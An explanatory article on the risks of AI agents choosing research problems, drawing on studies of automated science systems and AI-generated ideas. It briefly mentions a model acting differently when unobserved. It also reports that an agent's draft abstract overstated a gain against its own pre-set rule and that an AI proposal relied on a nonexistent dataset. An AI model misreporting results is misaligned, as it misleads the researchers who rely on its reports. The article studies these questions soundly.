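# Risks of letting AI systems choose which research problems to pursue

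## What choosing a research problem involves, and who does it now

Choosing a research problem means deciding which questions to pursue and which to leave. Scientists have nearly always done this themselves, even when machines did much of the work that followed. Systems built on large language models can now propose research questions, rank them, run the experiments and write up the results, so the people who use them must decide how much of the choosing to hand over. That decision carries its own risks, because research can be accurate and still address a badly chosen question. It matters a good deal in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, because an AI system that picks problems in that field helps decide which faults in AI systems people investigate.

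Most of the AI systems in question are agents, which are language models that plan and act over many steps using tools such as code and web search. *AI for Biologists* (2026) contrasts them with the chat models that became widely available in late 2022, which draw only on text up to a cutoff date and cannot run software or act on data. An agentic system connects a language model to a user, tools and often other agents. In the Virtual Lab, for example, one agent played the principal investigator and others played specialist scientists, and together they designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments.

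### Three decisions

A research area is the broad field or theme in which someone looks for a question, such as yeast metabolism. A research question is the specific problem that a study sets out to answer, such as whether extra arginine, an amino acid, makes yeast cells more sensitive to caffeine. A research agenda is the set of problems that a person, group or system works on, with the effort given to each. Effort is part of the definition because two groups with the same list of problems can have very different agendas if only one of them spends nine tenths of its time on a single problem.

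Choosing what to study involves three decisions, which different parties can make: which area to work in, which questions to pursue within it, and which results to report. Whoever makes the second decision formulates candidate questions, selects among them, and usually selects again as results make some lines of work look better than others. Reporting counts as part of the choice because outsiders know an agenda mainly through its publications. If a system tests fifty ideas and its operators publish the three that worked, readers will see an agenda of three problems and think far too well of the system's judgment, even if each published result is accurate.

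### What makes a problem worth choosing

In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Uri Alon (2009) complained that scientists rarely discuss openly how to choose a research problem. Without that discussion, he observed, young researchers can use a poor substitute, picking whatever seems likely to get them papers in valued journals and, through those papers, a job.

Alon's alternative is a diagram with two axes, feasibility and interest. Feasibility is how easy or hard a problem is, measured for example by the expected time to finish it, and it depends on the researchers' skills and their laboratory's technology. Interest is the increase in verifiable knowledge that the project should bring. One problem eliminates another if it is both easier and more interesting, and the problems that no other eliminates form the Pareto front. Suppose a laboratory has four candidates. One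 would take six months and rates 5 out of 10 for interest, another eight months and 2, another three years and 9, and the last four years and 4. The six-month project eliminates the eight-month and four-year ones, but not the three-year project, which is slower but more interesting. The choice between the remaining two depends on how much weight the chooser gives each axis. Alon would steer a new graduate student to the easy end of the front, for quick encouragement, and might let someone founding a laboratory take on a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects.

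Alon's scheme therefore includes importance and tractability explicitly, but it covers whether anyone can check the answer only through the word "verifiable". With AI systems, that question needs separate attention. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) advise in *Research with AI Agents* that agents are most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion they set beforehand. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of developments up to June 2026, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly find that, across the whole research process, AI does best on structured tasks with an outside check and much worse on tasks that call for novelty or scientific judgment.

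Developers often provide the outside check with a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, and a fix succeeds if it passes the project's own tests. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems scored about 20% on CORE-Bench in 2024 and close to 100% fifteen months later, according to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how much AI already speeds up its own research.

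Benchmark scores tend to serve as proxy scores, measurable numbers that stand in for what matters. Anthropic, for example, reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Human scientists have proxy scores too, such as the journal papers that Alon worried about. A problem with a convenient score may be important, but having such a score is not evidence that it is.

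Choosing a problem also involves considering what else the same effort could achieve. Alon's diagram allows for this by comparing problems with one another, but it covers only the problems that someone has put on it. If nobody has thought of the best one, the front will look complete without it. To prevent hasty choices, Alon does not let new students and postdocs in the laboratory commit to a problem until they have spent three months reading, discussing and planning. A typical project takes years, so a week spent choosing can save months.

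Researchers use the word "taste" for skill at judging which problems and approaches are worth the effort. Alon treats much of it as personal. In this view, interest is subjective, and scientists choose better when they ask what they would work on if they were the only person on earth. Researchers also keep choosing after the work starts. In Alon's description of a normal project, the researcher starts with a question and an expected answer, gets lost when experiments fail and assumptions collapse, and may then notice a different problem. If the new problem is more interesting and more feasible, the researcher can switch to it. An AI agent that works through a fixed list would miss the new problem, while one that changes course freely could end up far from what its users wanted.

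### How an error of choice differs from an error of execution

A poor choice of research problem can be harder to detect than a mistake in execution, which leaves signs such as code that computes the wrong quantity, a failed replication, or mismatched controls. Every experiment and statistic in a project can be correct even though a more valuable study was never done. To notice this, a reviewer has to compare the research agenda with problems absent from it, which requires knowing the whole field and judging what matters in it.

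Suppose a company assigns AI agents to research the safety of its next model. In a month they produce forty sound studies on how to make the model refuse dangerous requests more reliably, which the company can measure with an existing test. None of the studies examines whether the model behaves differently when it has reason to think no one is watching, which the company has no good way to test. An auditor who checks each study individually finds no faults. The company has learned something about refusals, but it may feel safer than it should.

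One reply is that errors of choice matter less once experiments become cheap, because a laboratory can try nearly everything. Costs have fallen. Kong and colleagues cite one system that writes complete papers for about $15 each and another that ran for 228 hours and produced a hundred papers. Anthropic makes a related argument that in AI development, ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It argues that much of this work needs little inspiration and that AI can do it.

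The argument is stronger for work on capabilities, where a failure tends to show up quickly in the next training run, than for safety, where a neglected problem may not affect anything that anyone is measuring. Easier execution has not removed the need to choose, even at Anthropic, where staff using capable models now come up with far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue. Experiments that take almost no human time still take computing power. Automation can also make a bad choice more wasteful. If people set the direction and agents do the rest, each researcher steers much more work than before, and a poor choice of problem misdirects all of it.

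### Who makes each decision in current systems

Several recent systems show how people and software now divide the work. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners released in 2024, takes machine-learning studies from idea to finished paper. A second version followed in 2025. Google's AI co-scientist uses a group of agents to generate hypotheses, so far mostly in biomedicine. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026), by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes an automated laboratory that forms and tests hypotheses about baker's yeast. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a molecular biology project in which about 950 agents searched a vast collection of genetic sequences.

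| System | Setting the area | Formulating and selecting the question | Selecting results to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | People, who supply working code for one topic in machine learning | The system, which proposes ideas, scores them and drops those too close to published work | Mainly the system, which writes papers from the experiments it completes |
| The AI Scientist, second version | People, who supply a broad topic | Mainly the system, which no longer needs the starting code | People, who picked three finished papers to submit to a workshop |
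| Google's AI co-scientist | The scientist who enters a research goal | Shared: agents generate and rank hypotheses, and scientists pick which to test | People |
| Chalmers yeast laboratory | People, who define the scope and limits | Software, which mines a database for patterns and ranks them by statistical weight | Software stores every outcome; people wrote the paper |
| Anthropic's 950 agents | People, who chose one family of enzymes | Agents, which surveyed the family, noticed an anomaly and shortlisted candidates | People, who wrote a preprint about one discovery |

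People set the area in every row. The middle column varies most, and a single word such as "software" can cover very different ways of choosing.

At Chalmers, researchers and statistical software choose the hypotheses, and language models are used only afterwards, to plan the experiments. The group began with a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, restricted to things its own equipment could act on. A pattern-mining program extracted 735 logical rules from the database, and a regression linked those rules to measured levels of amino acids inside the cells. This gave 1,933 hypotheses, each with a weight. The researchers concentrated on the most common kind, in which a nutrient changes how well cells withstand a harmful chemical, and the software selected the hypothesis with the highest weight for each amino acid. GPT-4o, a language model, then drafted several experimental plans. Another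 agent chose the best plan, a person reviewed it for safety, and robots carried it out.

Brunnsåker and colleagues report on nine hypotheses, fewer than one in two hundred of those the software had generated. These were selected by the strength of a statistical association, and nothing in the procedure estimated how much an answer would matter to biology. Availability also affected the choice. When the software used data from an experiment with formic acid to find a follow-up question, it took the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had in stock, aminoadipate, which partially protected cells against the acid. The group acknowledges that a larger version would need stricter selection to get the most information from each run.

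The system handles results well. Its database keeps every outcome, including refuted predictions such as the one that arginine would help cells survive lithium. In one case, data from an earlier control experiment contradicted a new hypothesis about proline, so the laboratory could move that hypothesis down the list without running a new experiment.

Anthropic's project gave its agents more freedom within the area. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, as a test case, as they explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They had in mind that a conventional search program sorts sequences by features its designers list in advance and so misses any oddity outside the list, while a human expert who might notice the oddity cannot read billions of sequences. The agents surveyed the enzymes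 across 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. They found 3,500 candidate systems and cut these to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One of the top candidates was an enzyme family that sits beside a long array of repeated DNA, and the session transcripts show that the agents picked it out by reading the sequences directly.

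Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a discovery made with "only high-level direction from our scientists". That phrase fairly describes the middle column of the table, though the direction included the choice of enzyme. The value of the discovery is less clear, because the company's experts do not yet know what the new system does (Bassi, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, 2026). The announcement annoyed some biologists. According to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), one objected that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, in a widely shared post that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed. If so, the harder judgment is which of many oddities deserve years of laboratory work, and the project has not yet run long enough to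 show how well the agents made that judgment in their shortlist.

### What developers say people still decide

Anthropic says that its junior employees carry out tasks someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and find their own method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. It reports that Claude, its language model, has progressed through most of these levels. When asked to speed up code that trains a small model, Claude achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The task came with a fixed goal and measure of success. Anthropic still sees large gaps when Claude has to choose the goal. It says people are still better at picking the problems that matter, telling sound results from doubtful ones, and seeing when to abandon an approach.

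The same division appears in the company's experiment with automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are AI agents that propose, run and revise alignment experiments. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

Anthropic has also tried to measure a small part of research judgment. It looked at real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It gave various Claude models the session up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model from November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best from April 2026 won 64%.

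The rise between models is informative, but the 64% does not mean that Claude now has better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. In all of these sessions, somebody had already posed the problem. Knowing what to try next when a training run crashes is useful and probably part of research taste, but it falls short of deciding whether the run was worth doing.

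Researchers elsewhere divide the work between people and AI in much the same way. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), Ross King, who led the Chalmers study and has built robot scientists since the 2000s, says that human scientists "remain essential for defining research priorities". The published study describes a narrower human role, in which the only intellectual input people need to supply is the framework's scope and limits. The two statements are compatible, because setting the scope also sets the priorities, at least in outline. Kong and colleagues likewise want researchers to keep responsibility for judgment and experimental design.

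People disagree about how long this will last, even within Anthropic. The company concedes that more computing power and data might never produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. But it thinks AI systems are more likely to acquire this taste, as they acquired other skills they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute and co-wrote the company's account, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that people outside the technology have always had to come up with the ideas. He also thinks it more likely than not that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build a better version of itself without help.

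## One AI system that writes and selects its own research questions

At Chalmers and in Anthropic's enzyme project, people chose a fairly narrow area and decided what to publish. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) tried to reduce the human input to one or two sentences naming an area. An AI agent then formulates a question, carries out the study on a laptop and writes the paper. Fujimura also committed to reporting every evaluation run, so readers can see the system's weak choices as well as its better ones.

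### From an area to a question

The system consists of an off-the-shelf coding agent, a document of instructions and two "skills" (packaged directions for a particular job), one for formulating the question and one for peer review. In the evaluation runs, the research area was a new technology applied to a societal problem, and the agent took 33 to 72 minutes to choose a topic.

The agent first writes down three obvious candidate questions. It then lists six or seven recent technologies and looks for problems in other fields that each might help solve, a step that Fujimura calls divergence. This adds 12 to 14 candidates. Starting from technologies strongly favors questions that have recently become answerable, so an important problem that researchers could have tackled just as well ten years ago has little chance of being selected.

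Six checks follow, each for a known way that a question can fail. They include whether the agent can use the technology or its published outputs on its machine, whether public data exist to test an answer against, and whether earlier work already covers the question. Another check, the closest to a test of importance, requires that each possible answer would change a decision for the people who use the result. The others mostly concern what Alon would call feasibility, or whether anyone could check the answer.

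The agent scores the candidate questions on seven axes, five of which count toward the total. After some short feasibility tests, it sends its top five to another model for criticism, which costs about $2, and then makes its selection. The agent and the critic are both GPT models, so the critic may share some of the agent's tendencies.

In one run, the second-highest-scoring candidate question was whether a general model for separating sounds preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped this question because it could not get the model's weights or outputs. A biologist might have written to the developers and waited, but the agent had twelve working hours to produce a draft. It chose instead a question about wetlands that it could answer with public data.

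Claude Opus 5.5 reviews the draft and reruns the study from its records, and the agent then revises the paper. A separate management agent uses fixed messages to forward the review and to restart the work after interruptions. In the evaluation runs, humans only supplied an access key and opened the terminal.

### How much depends on the sentence that sets the area

Fujimura made 13 development runs before the evaluation, changing the instructions between runs. When the area was "computer science", the agent chose topics such as document retrieval and caches, which store recently used data for fast access. Fujimura also tried "AI-era problems" as the area. After Fujimura added one sentence pointing toward societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates concerned society, and the papers that followed covered entirely different topics.

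In one development run, the topics resembled the agent's own working limits. Agents in this system work under many such limits. In the later runs, for example, they had a deadline, usage limits stopped them for up to six hours in total, and software compacted their conversations when these grew too long.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, found a stronger form of this behavior. The study ran six models three times each, gave them no task, and told them they could do what they wanted. In 11 of the 18 runs the agents studied themselves, either by experimenting on their own behavior or by developing theories of their own nature. One Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in its next cycle of work, got it wrong, and designed a better experiment. In the other seven runs the agents set themselves projects, such as a new algorithm modeled on ant colonies. The prompt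 told the agents that they existed in cycles, and their only tools were a memory store and a way to message the operator. This setup probably encouraged the introspection, and an agent with a vague brief may simply study whatever is available to it.

The development runs cannot isolate the effect of the added sentence. According to Fujimura, the same research model chose caches under one setting and societal problems under another, but the model, its working environment and other parts of the instructions also changed over the series. The decisive edit both removed the named field and added the hint about society, and Fujimura has not tested a version with neither. Still, a shift in 14 of 15 candidates is large, and the sentence about society probably contributed to it.

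Controlled tests of wording have found much smaller effects, but they changed a different sort of wording. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of a few related papers and asked for one new idea, repeating this for 11,683 sets of papers. Their original prompt mentioned "synthesizing" ideas, which might have encouraged proposals that connect separate lines of work, so they reran two models with more neutral verbs. The share of ideas motivated by such a connection fell from about 50% to 45% for Qwen3-8B and rose from about 52% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Asking directly for originality also seems to have limited effect. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) instructed every agent system they tested to look beyond the papers supplied, but the resulting ideas still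 did not substantially widen the range of exploration.

These results would be consistent with each other if agents respond strongly to being given a subject but only weakly to being told how to think. If so, whoever writes the instructions has a good deal of control over what an agent studies but much less over how original its questions are.

### Five runs under one setting

For the evaluation, Fujimura translated the instructions into English, ran a pilot and froze the system. Under a plan registered in advance, runs 015 to 019 would count, the pilot (run 014) would not, and nobody could exclude or repeat a run after seeing its result. After seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot and cancel run 019, and discloses this as a deviation. The pilot had used the same instructions, models and settings. Counting it did not make the system look better, since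 the pilot later received the lowest score from one outside reviewer and tied for the lowest from the other. But the change removed a run that had been included before anyone could know its result.

Four of the five chosen studies used satellite embeddings. Each embedding is a list of numbers representing a year of satellite observations of one patch of ground. The table gives each study's question, answer, and average overall score from two AI reviewers on a ten-point scale.

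| Run | Question | Answer in the final paper | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 014 | Can yearly satellite embeddings help screen for one-year changes in US tree cover? | The corrections tested did not consistently help, and a directly trained classifier scored higher | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 015 | How much do published forecast summaries reveal about the chance that several places exceed a temperature together? | Probabilities for single places leave wide bounds; adding those for every pair nearly settles it | 6.0 | 4.0 |
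| 016 | How should one resample locations to estimate changes in Swiss crop diversity? | Revisiting the same places beat picking new ones, but predicting no change was better still | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 017 | How does the choice of training points affect whether a map recovers small wetlands? | Embeddings beat seasonal images in the planned test, but the gain did not transfer reliably | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 018 | Do embeddings help match wetlands with similar water regimes? | The agent could not establish a gain over ordinary terrain and water data | 5.0 | 4.0 |

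The agents wrote 77 candidates. Fujimura's classification puts them in nine fields, led by the environment (17), disasters and water (14), and food and agriculture (12), with cultural heritage last (3). Every candidate concerned society or the environment, and none concerned AI or research practice. The same system had chosen caches as a topic when its instructions said computer science, so this list alone is not good evidence that the agent cares about wetlands and floods.

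The candidates' starting points were less varied than their nine fields suggest. AlphaEarth, a source of satellite embeddings, and GenCast, a weather model, appeared on the agent's list of technologies in all five runs. Chronos, which forecasts time series, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules, each appeared in four. The first "obvious" candidate was about heat in every run. Fujimura attributes part of this convergence to the requirement for a recent technology with public outputs and public data to test them against, which few resources meet. Availability also limited the yeast laboratory at Chalmers, which took the highest-ranked compound it had in stock.

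Fujimura reports that no run could see another, but only separate configuration and instructions kept them apart, and no technical barrier prevented access. If an agent had found work from an earlier run, that would explain some of the repetition.

The agent also had room to interpret the rules. In run 015, it acknowledged in its selection record that someone could have studied the mathematical question before 2024. It still judged that the question met the requirement to depend on a new capability, because low-compute forecasts from AI weather models provided a motive for studying it and some extra data.

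### What the critic and the reviewers found

Across the five runs, the critic raised 119 points about the leading candidates, and the agents adopted 89 of them at least in part. These points changed how the agents studied their questions but never which candidate they chose. In the Swiss crop study, the agent had planned to use the same computer-classified map both to calibrate its method and to check it, so errors in the map would have affected both steps. After the critique, it switched to farmers' declarations. In the forecasting study, the critic pointed out that some of the expected narrowing of the bounds was mathematically certain and could not count as a finding.

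This pattern could mean that the agents had already picked their best candidates, or that the critic came too late, after the agents had cut the list to five. The advice they declined typically included proposals about candidates they had already rejected, which suggests some reluctance to reopen the choice. Fujimura did not run the system without a critic, so the critic's effect on the final papers is unknown.

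The reviewer inside each run reproduced the numbers in all five drafts. Its main objections concerned interpretation. The most serious came in run 018, where the agent's planned controls with shuffled embeddings produced changes as large as the real embeddings did. Before seeing the results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying such results, but the draft's abstract presented the gain without applying it. After the review, the agent changed its conclusion to the one in the table. The agents adopted all 40 of the reviewer's findings in full or in part, but no reviewer inside the system checked the final versions.

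Fujimura then had Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder assess each final paper twice. On five-point scales, Gemini's scores averaged 4.4 for correctness but only 3.0 for novelty and 2.6 for generality. Muse's averaged 3.8, 2.2 and 2.0. Gemini rated every paper good enough for a workshop. Muse agreed in three of its ten reviews and rated the paper borderline in the other seven. Neither model gave any paper a clear yes for the main program of a leading venue.

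The scores for correctness and novelty fit the distinction between errors of execution and errors of choice. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. In the tree-cover study, for example, the agent tested a correction to satellite data that needed little correction, so it was likely from the start to find no consistent benefit. A person might have seen this in an afternoon and picked something else, although people also publish studies with predictable answers. Fujimura thinks the system is weakest at choosing questions that matter and that the study's design does not already answer.

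Language models made all of these judgments. Fujimura did not calibrate the reviewers against human decisions, so "workshop level" is a rough guide, and a human evaluation is planned but not yet done. The low marks for novelty and generality are somewhat more credible because models from three developers gave them, but such models can share blind spots. The study also has a single author. Claude Opus 5.5, which reviewed the drafts during the runs, also managed the project and drafted the paper from the project's records. Fujimura decided the scope and claims and reviewed the text.

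### Instructions, procedure and model

The instructions set the research area, and the rules about public technology and data explain at least part of the tendency toward satellites. The model's contribution is harder to estimate because Fujimura used one research model throughout the evaluation and did not test the effect of removing any part of the procedure. Other experiments have varied these factors separately, on smaller tasks.

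Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, kept the topic and instructions fixed and changed only which eight papers a model received before proposing an idea. They compared five methods of choosing the papers with giving the model no papers, and collected 45,000 ideas from ten models. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written without papers. For four of the five methods, ideas pooled across different sets of papers were 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse than ideas written without papers. Average quality and novelty changed much less. The researchers measured diversity as the distance between embeddings of the texts, so different wording could make two ideas count as further apart than they are.

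A paper's position in the list also affected its influence on the model. The researchers estimated each paper's influence by removing it and measuring how much the model's word predictions changed. Even when they shuffled the list, whichever paper came first received 21.7% to 34.5% of the total influence, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. A programmer who sorts search results by date or citations may therefore steer an agent's questions without meaning to.

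Models also have preferences among research directions that often persist when the prompt is reworded. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) showed eight models a project's goal and results with two possible next steps. The project's own authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. Across 80 such pairs, drawn from 19 machine-learning papers, they found 169 cases in which a model preferred the outside suggestion whichever option came first. When they reworded the prompt in four different ways, 66.9% to 80.5% of these preferences persisted, depending on the change, and most of the rest came to depend on the order of the options.

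For one project, on an efficient way of adapting language models, GPT-5.2 Pro chose to test whether the method generalizes, while Gemini 3 Pro chose to build it into existing software, so changing the model would have changed the next study. Often it would not have, because at least four of the eight models had the same outside preference for 24 of the 80 pairs. The preferences also depend on the instructions. When Trehan and Chopra removed the statement of the project's goal, only about half of the two Gemini models' preferences stayed the same.

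How much models differ also seems to depend on what they can do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models free time. When the models could only write, a labeling model classed 84% of the 400 essays as contemplative. When they had web search and a command line, their choices diverged. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended toward mathematical pictures such as Mandelbrot sets, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Each session lasted at most ten turns, far less than a research project, and nobody had asked the models to do research.

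Another model following Fujimura's procedure might choose different questions from the same area, or it might find the same satellite data. Giving several models the same area sentence, and then giving one model several area sentences, would help separate the influence of the model from that of the sentence. Fujimura expects a narrower setting, such as a named dataset or a decision that a particular user faces, to produce more specific questions, but has not yet tested this.

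## How AI-generated ideas fare when researchers carry them out

Fujimura's system carried out its own ideas, and other AI models judged the papers. Researchers at Stanford University instead used human experts at each stage to test AI-generated ideas. In a 2024 study, experts rated proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI agent had written them, and found the agent's more novel. In a 2025 follow-up, experts spent about 100 hours each carrying out some of these proposals, and the agent's advantage disappeared. This difference matters for problem selection because people usually have to choose between ideas before anyone knows how they will turn out.

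### The 2024 comparison

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Most were PhD students, and all had published at a major AI conference. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas. The 24 who did both did not review their own. The writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each writer received $300, with another $1,000 for the five best-rated ideas.

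Every idea concerned prompting, or how to instruct a language model, because researchers could later test such ideas without expensive hardware. The seven topics were social bias, coding, safety, multilingual use, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty. For each idea a person submitted, the AI agent supplied one on the same topic. Matching the topics kept reviewers' preferences among them from affecting the comparison, but it meant the study did not test whether an AI system would choose a worthwhile topic.

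The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024. For each topic, it searched for relevant papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and expanded the rest into full proposals. It then ranked the proposals over five rounds of pairwise comparisons, matching those with similar numbers of wins. The agent's top-ranked proposals formed one group. Si picked a second group by hand from the same pool, and about a third of those ideas were also in the first group.

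To keep presentation from influencing the scores, all the proposals followed one template that covered the problem, motivation, method, experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them in a uniform style, and Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

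The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four for each idea, and scored the ideas from 1 to 10. Novelty averaged 4.84 for the human ideas, 5.64 for the agent's own top picks and 5.81 for the ones Si picked. On the review form, 5 meant that an idea differed from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and 6 meant it probably differed enough. The AI ideas therefore averaged around the threshold for a new paper, better than the human ideas but far from groundbreaking. The difference in novelty remained significant when Si and colleagues averaged the scores by idea or by reviewer, and when they fitted a statistical model that accounted for both.

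The human ideas scored slightly higher on feasibility, at 6.61, than the two groups of AI ideas, at 6.34 and 6.44. The researchers described the AI ideas as slightly less feasible, but the difference was not significant in any of the four analyses, so their data do not establish this.

Reviewers' overall scores for ideas correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers also disagreed a good deal. When the researchers split each idea's reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed on the best and worst quarters of the ideas 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement on the same measure was 72% for a set of papers submitted to a major AI conference, where reviewers could see results.

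Some reviewers criticized the AI proposals for vague methods, datasets that did not suit the question and missing comparisons with simpler approaches. One proposal required further training of a model with 176 billion parameters, although the agent had been instructed to propose feasible projects. The human ideas tended to stay closer to existing work and well-known problems.

The agent also repeated many of its ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 per topic were left after the software removed duplicates, and new batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas. The number of distinct ideas may be even lower, because the software treated two ideas as duplicates only if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.8. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting", which both ask a model to consider several answers at once and weigh them, scored 0.77, so they did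 not count as duplicates. Rating ideas one at a time cannot reveal this repetition, which is one reason Chen and colleagues compared the whole distributions of AI and human ideas.

### Carrying out 43 of the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, took 19 of the expert ideas and 24 of the AI ideas and recruited 43 researchers to carry out one each. The participants named their preferred topics and received a random idea within those topics, so they could not pick the most promising ones. They did not know whether their idea came from an expert or an AI. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average, for which they were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus.

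Each participant submitted code and a paper of at least four pages. Participants could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset or the models tested, but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per idea in both groups. 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

The table gives average scores out of ten. The scores before execution come from the 2024 reviewers. For effectiveness, those reviewers predicted how well a method would work, while the later reviewers judged its actual results.

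| Score | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on each of four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall score. The expert ideas lost 0.63 points overall and hardly changed on the other three. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four, by about 1.0 points more on novelty, 1.8 more on both excitement and effectiveness, and 1.3 more overall.

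The AI ideas' novelty score fell even though the proposed methods had stayed the same. This may be because some proposals sounded more original than they turned out to be once somebody had to specify how they worked. The second set of reviewers could also count papers published up to December 2024 as existing work, while the first set had stopped at July. That seems a less likely explanation, because it would apply to the expert ideas too, and their novelty score did not change.

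After execution, the expert ideas scored higher than the AI ideas on all four measures, but the evidence for this reversal is weaker than the evidence for the fall in the AI ideas' scores. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the differences was significant. When they counted each review separately, the expert ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but reviews of the same paper are not independent. Neither group did well, because an overall score of 4 meant acceptable work that a major conference would reject.

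Reviewers' scores for the written proposals also did little to predict which ideas would turn out well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was -0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the expert ideas. For excitement about the AI ideas it was -0.32, so the more exciting proposals tended, if anything, to produce less exciting papers. These correlations are imprecise because each group had only about 20 ideas, but they don't support generating many ideas and pursuing the ones reviewers like best.

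### What reviewers could see only afterwards

One of the AI ideas, Differential Confidence Mapping, addressed language models' tendency to be overconfident in wrong answers. The agent proposed asking a model to compare its confidence on pairs of related questions, such as what the capital of France is and what the country's third-largest city is. Software would combine many comparisons into a map and use it to correct the model's stated confidence on new questions. Reviewers gave the proposal 6.0 for both novelty and excitement, 5.0 for expected effectiveness and 5.3 overall.

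The researcher who carried out the idea compared it with two simpler methods. One adjusts the model's stated confidence with a fitted formula. The other asks the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree. All three answered about 81% or 82% of questions correctly. Average calibration error, the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.006 for the new method at its best setting and 0.004 for the fitted formula. The new method was better than repeated asking at deciding which questions to leave unanswered, scoring 0.8 against 0.7, but its score dropped to 0.6 at a slightly different setting.

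A reader of the proposal could see that the approach was unusual and sensibly motivated, but only the experiments could show that building an elaborate map gained so little over a simple formula. Reviewers of the finished paper raised its novelty score slightly, to 6.3, but gave it 3.5 for excitement, 2.3 for effectiveness and 2.3 overall.

The reviewers' comments show the same shift. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work, and some wrote that a paper would be exciting if the experiments showed a large improvement. Reviewers of finished papers nearly always discussed the results. They also found more faults in the experiments, such as weak comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements. One AI idea, Empathetic Cascading Networks, lost marks because it did little better than a basic prompt for empathy.

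Some AI proposals were also appealing because they included experiments that were easy to describe but expensive to do. Six of the 24 called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to assess the model's answers. The participants replaced these assessments with automatic ones to save time and money. In one case, a reviewer of the proposal had called the planned study with native speakers a possible major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticized the lack of human assessment. These replacements explain only a small part of the overall fall, since leaving out all six ideas hardly changed the results. Another AI proposal relied partly on a dataset that does not exist.

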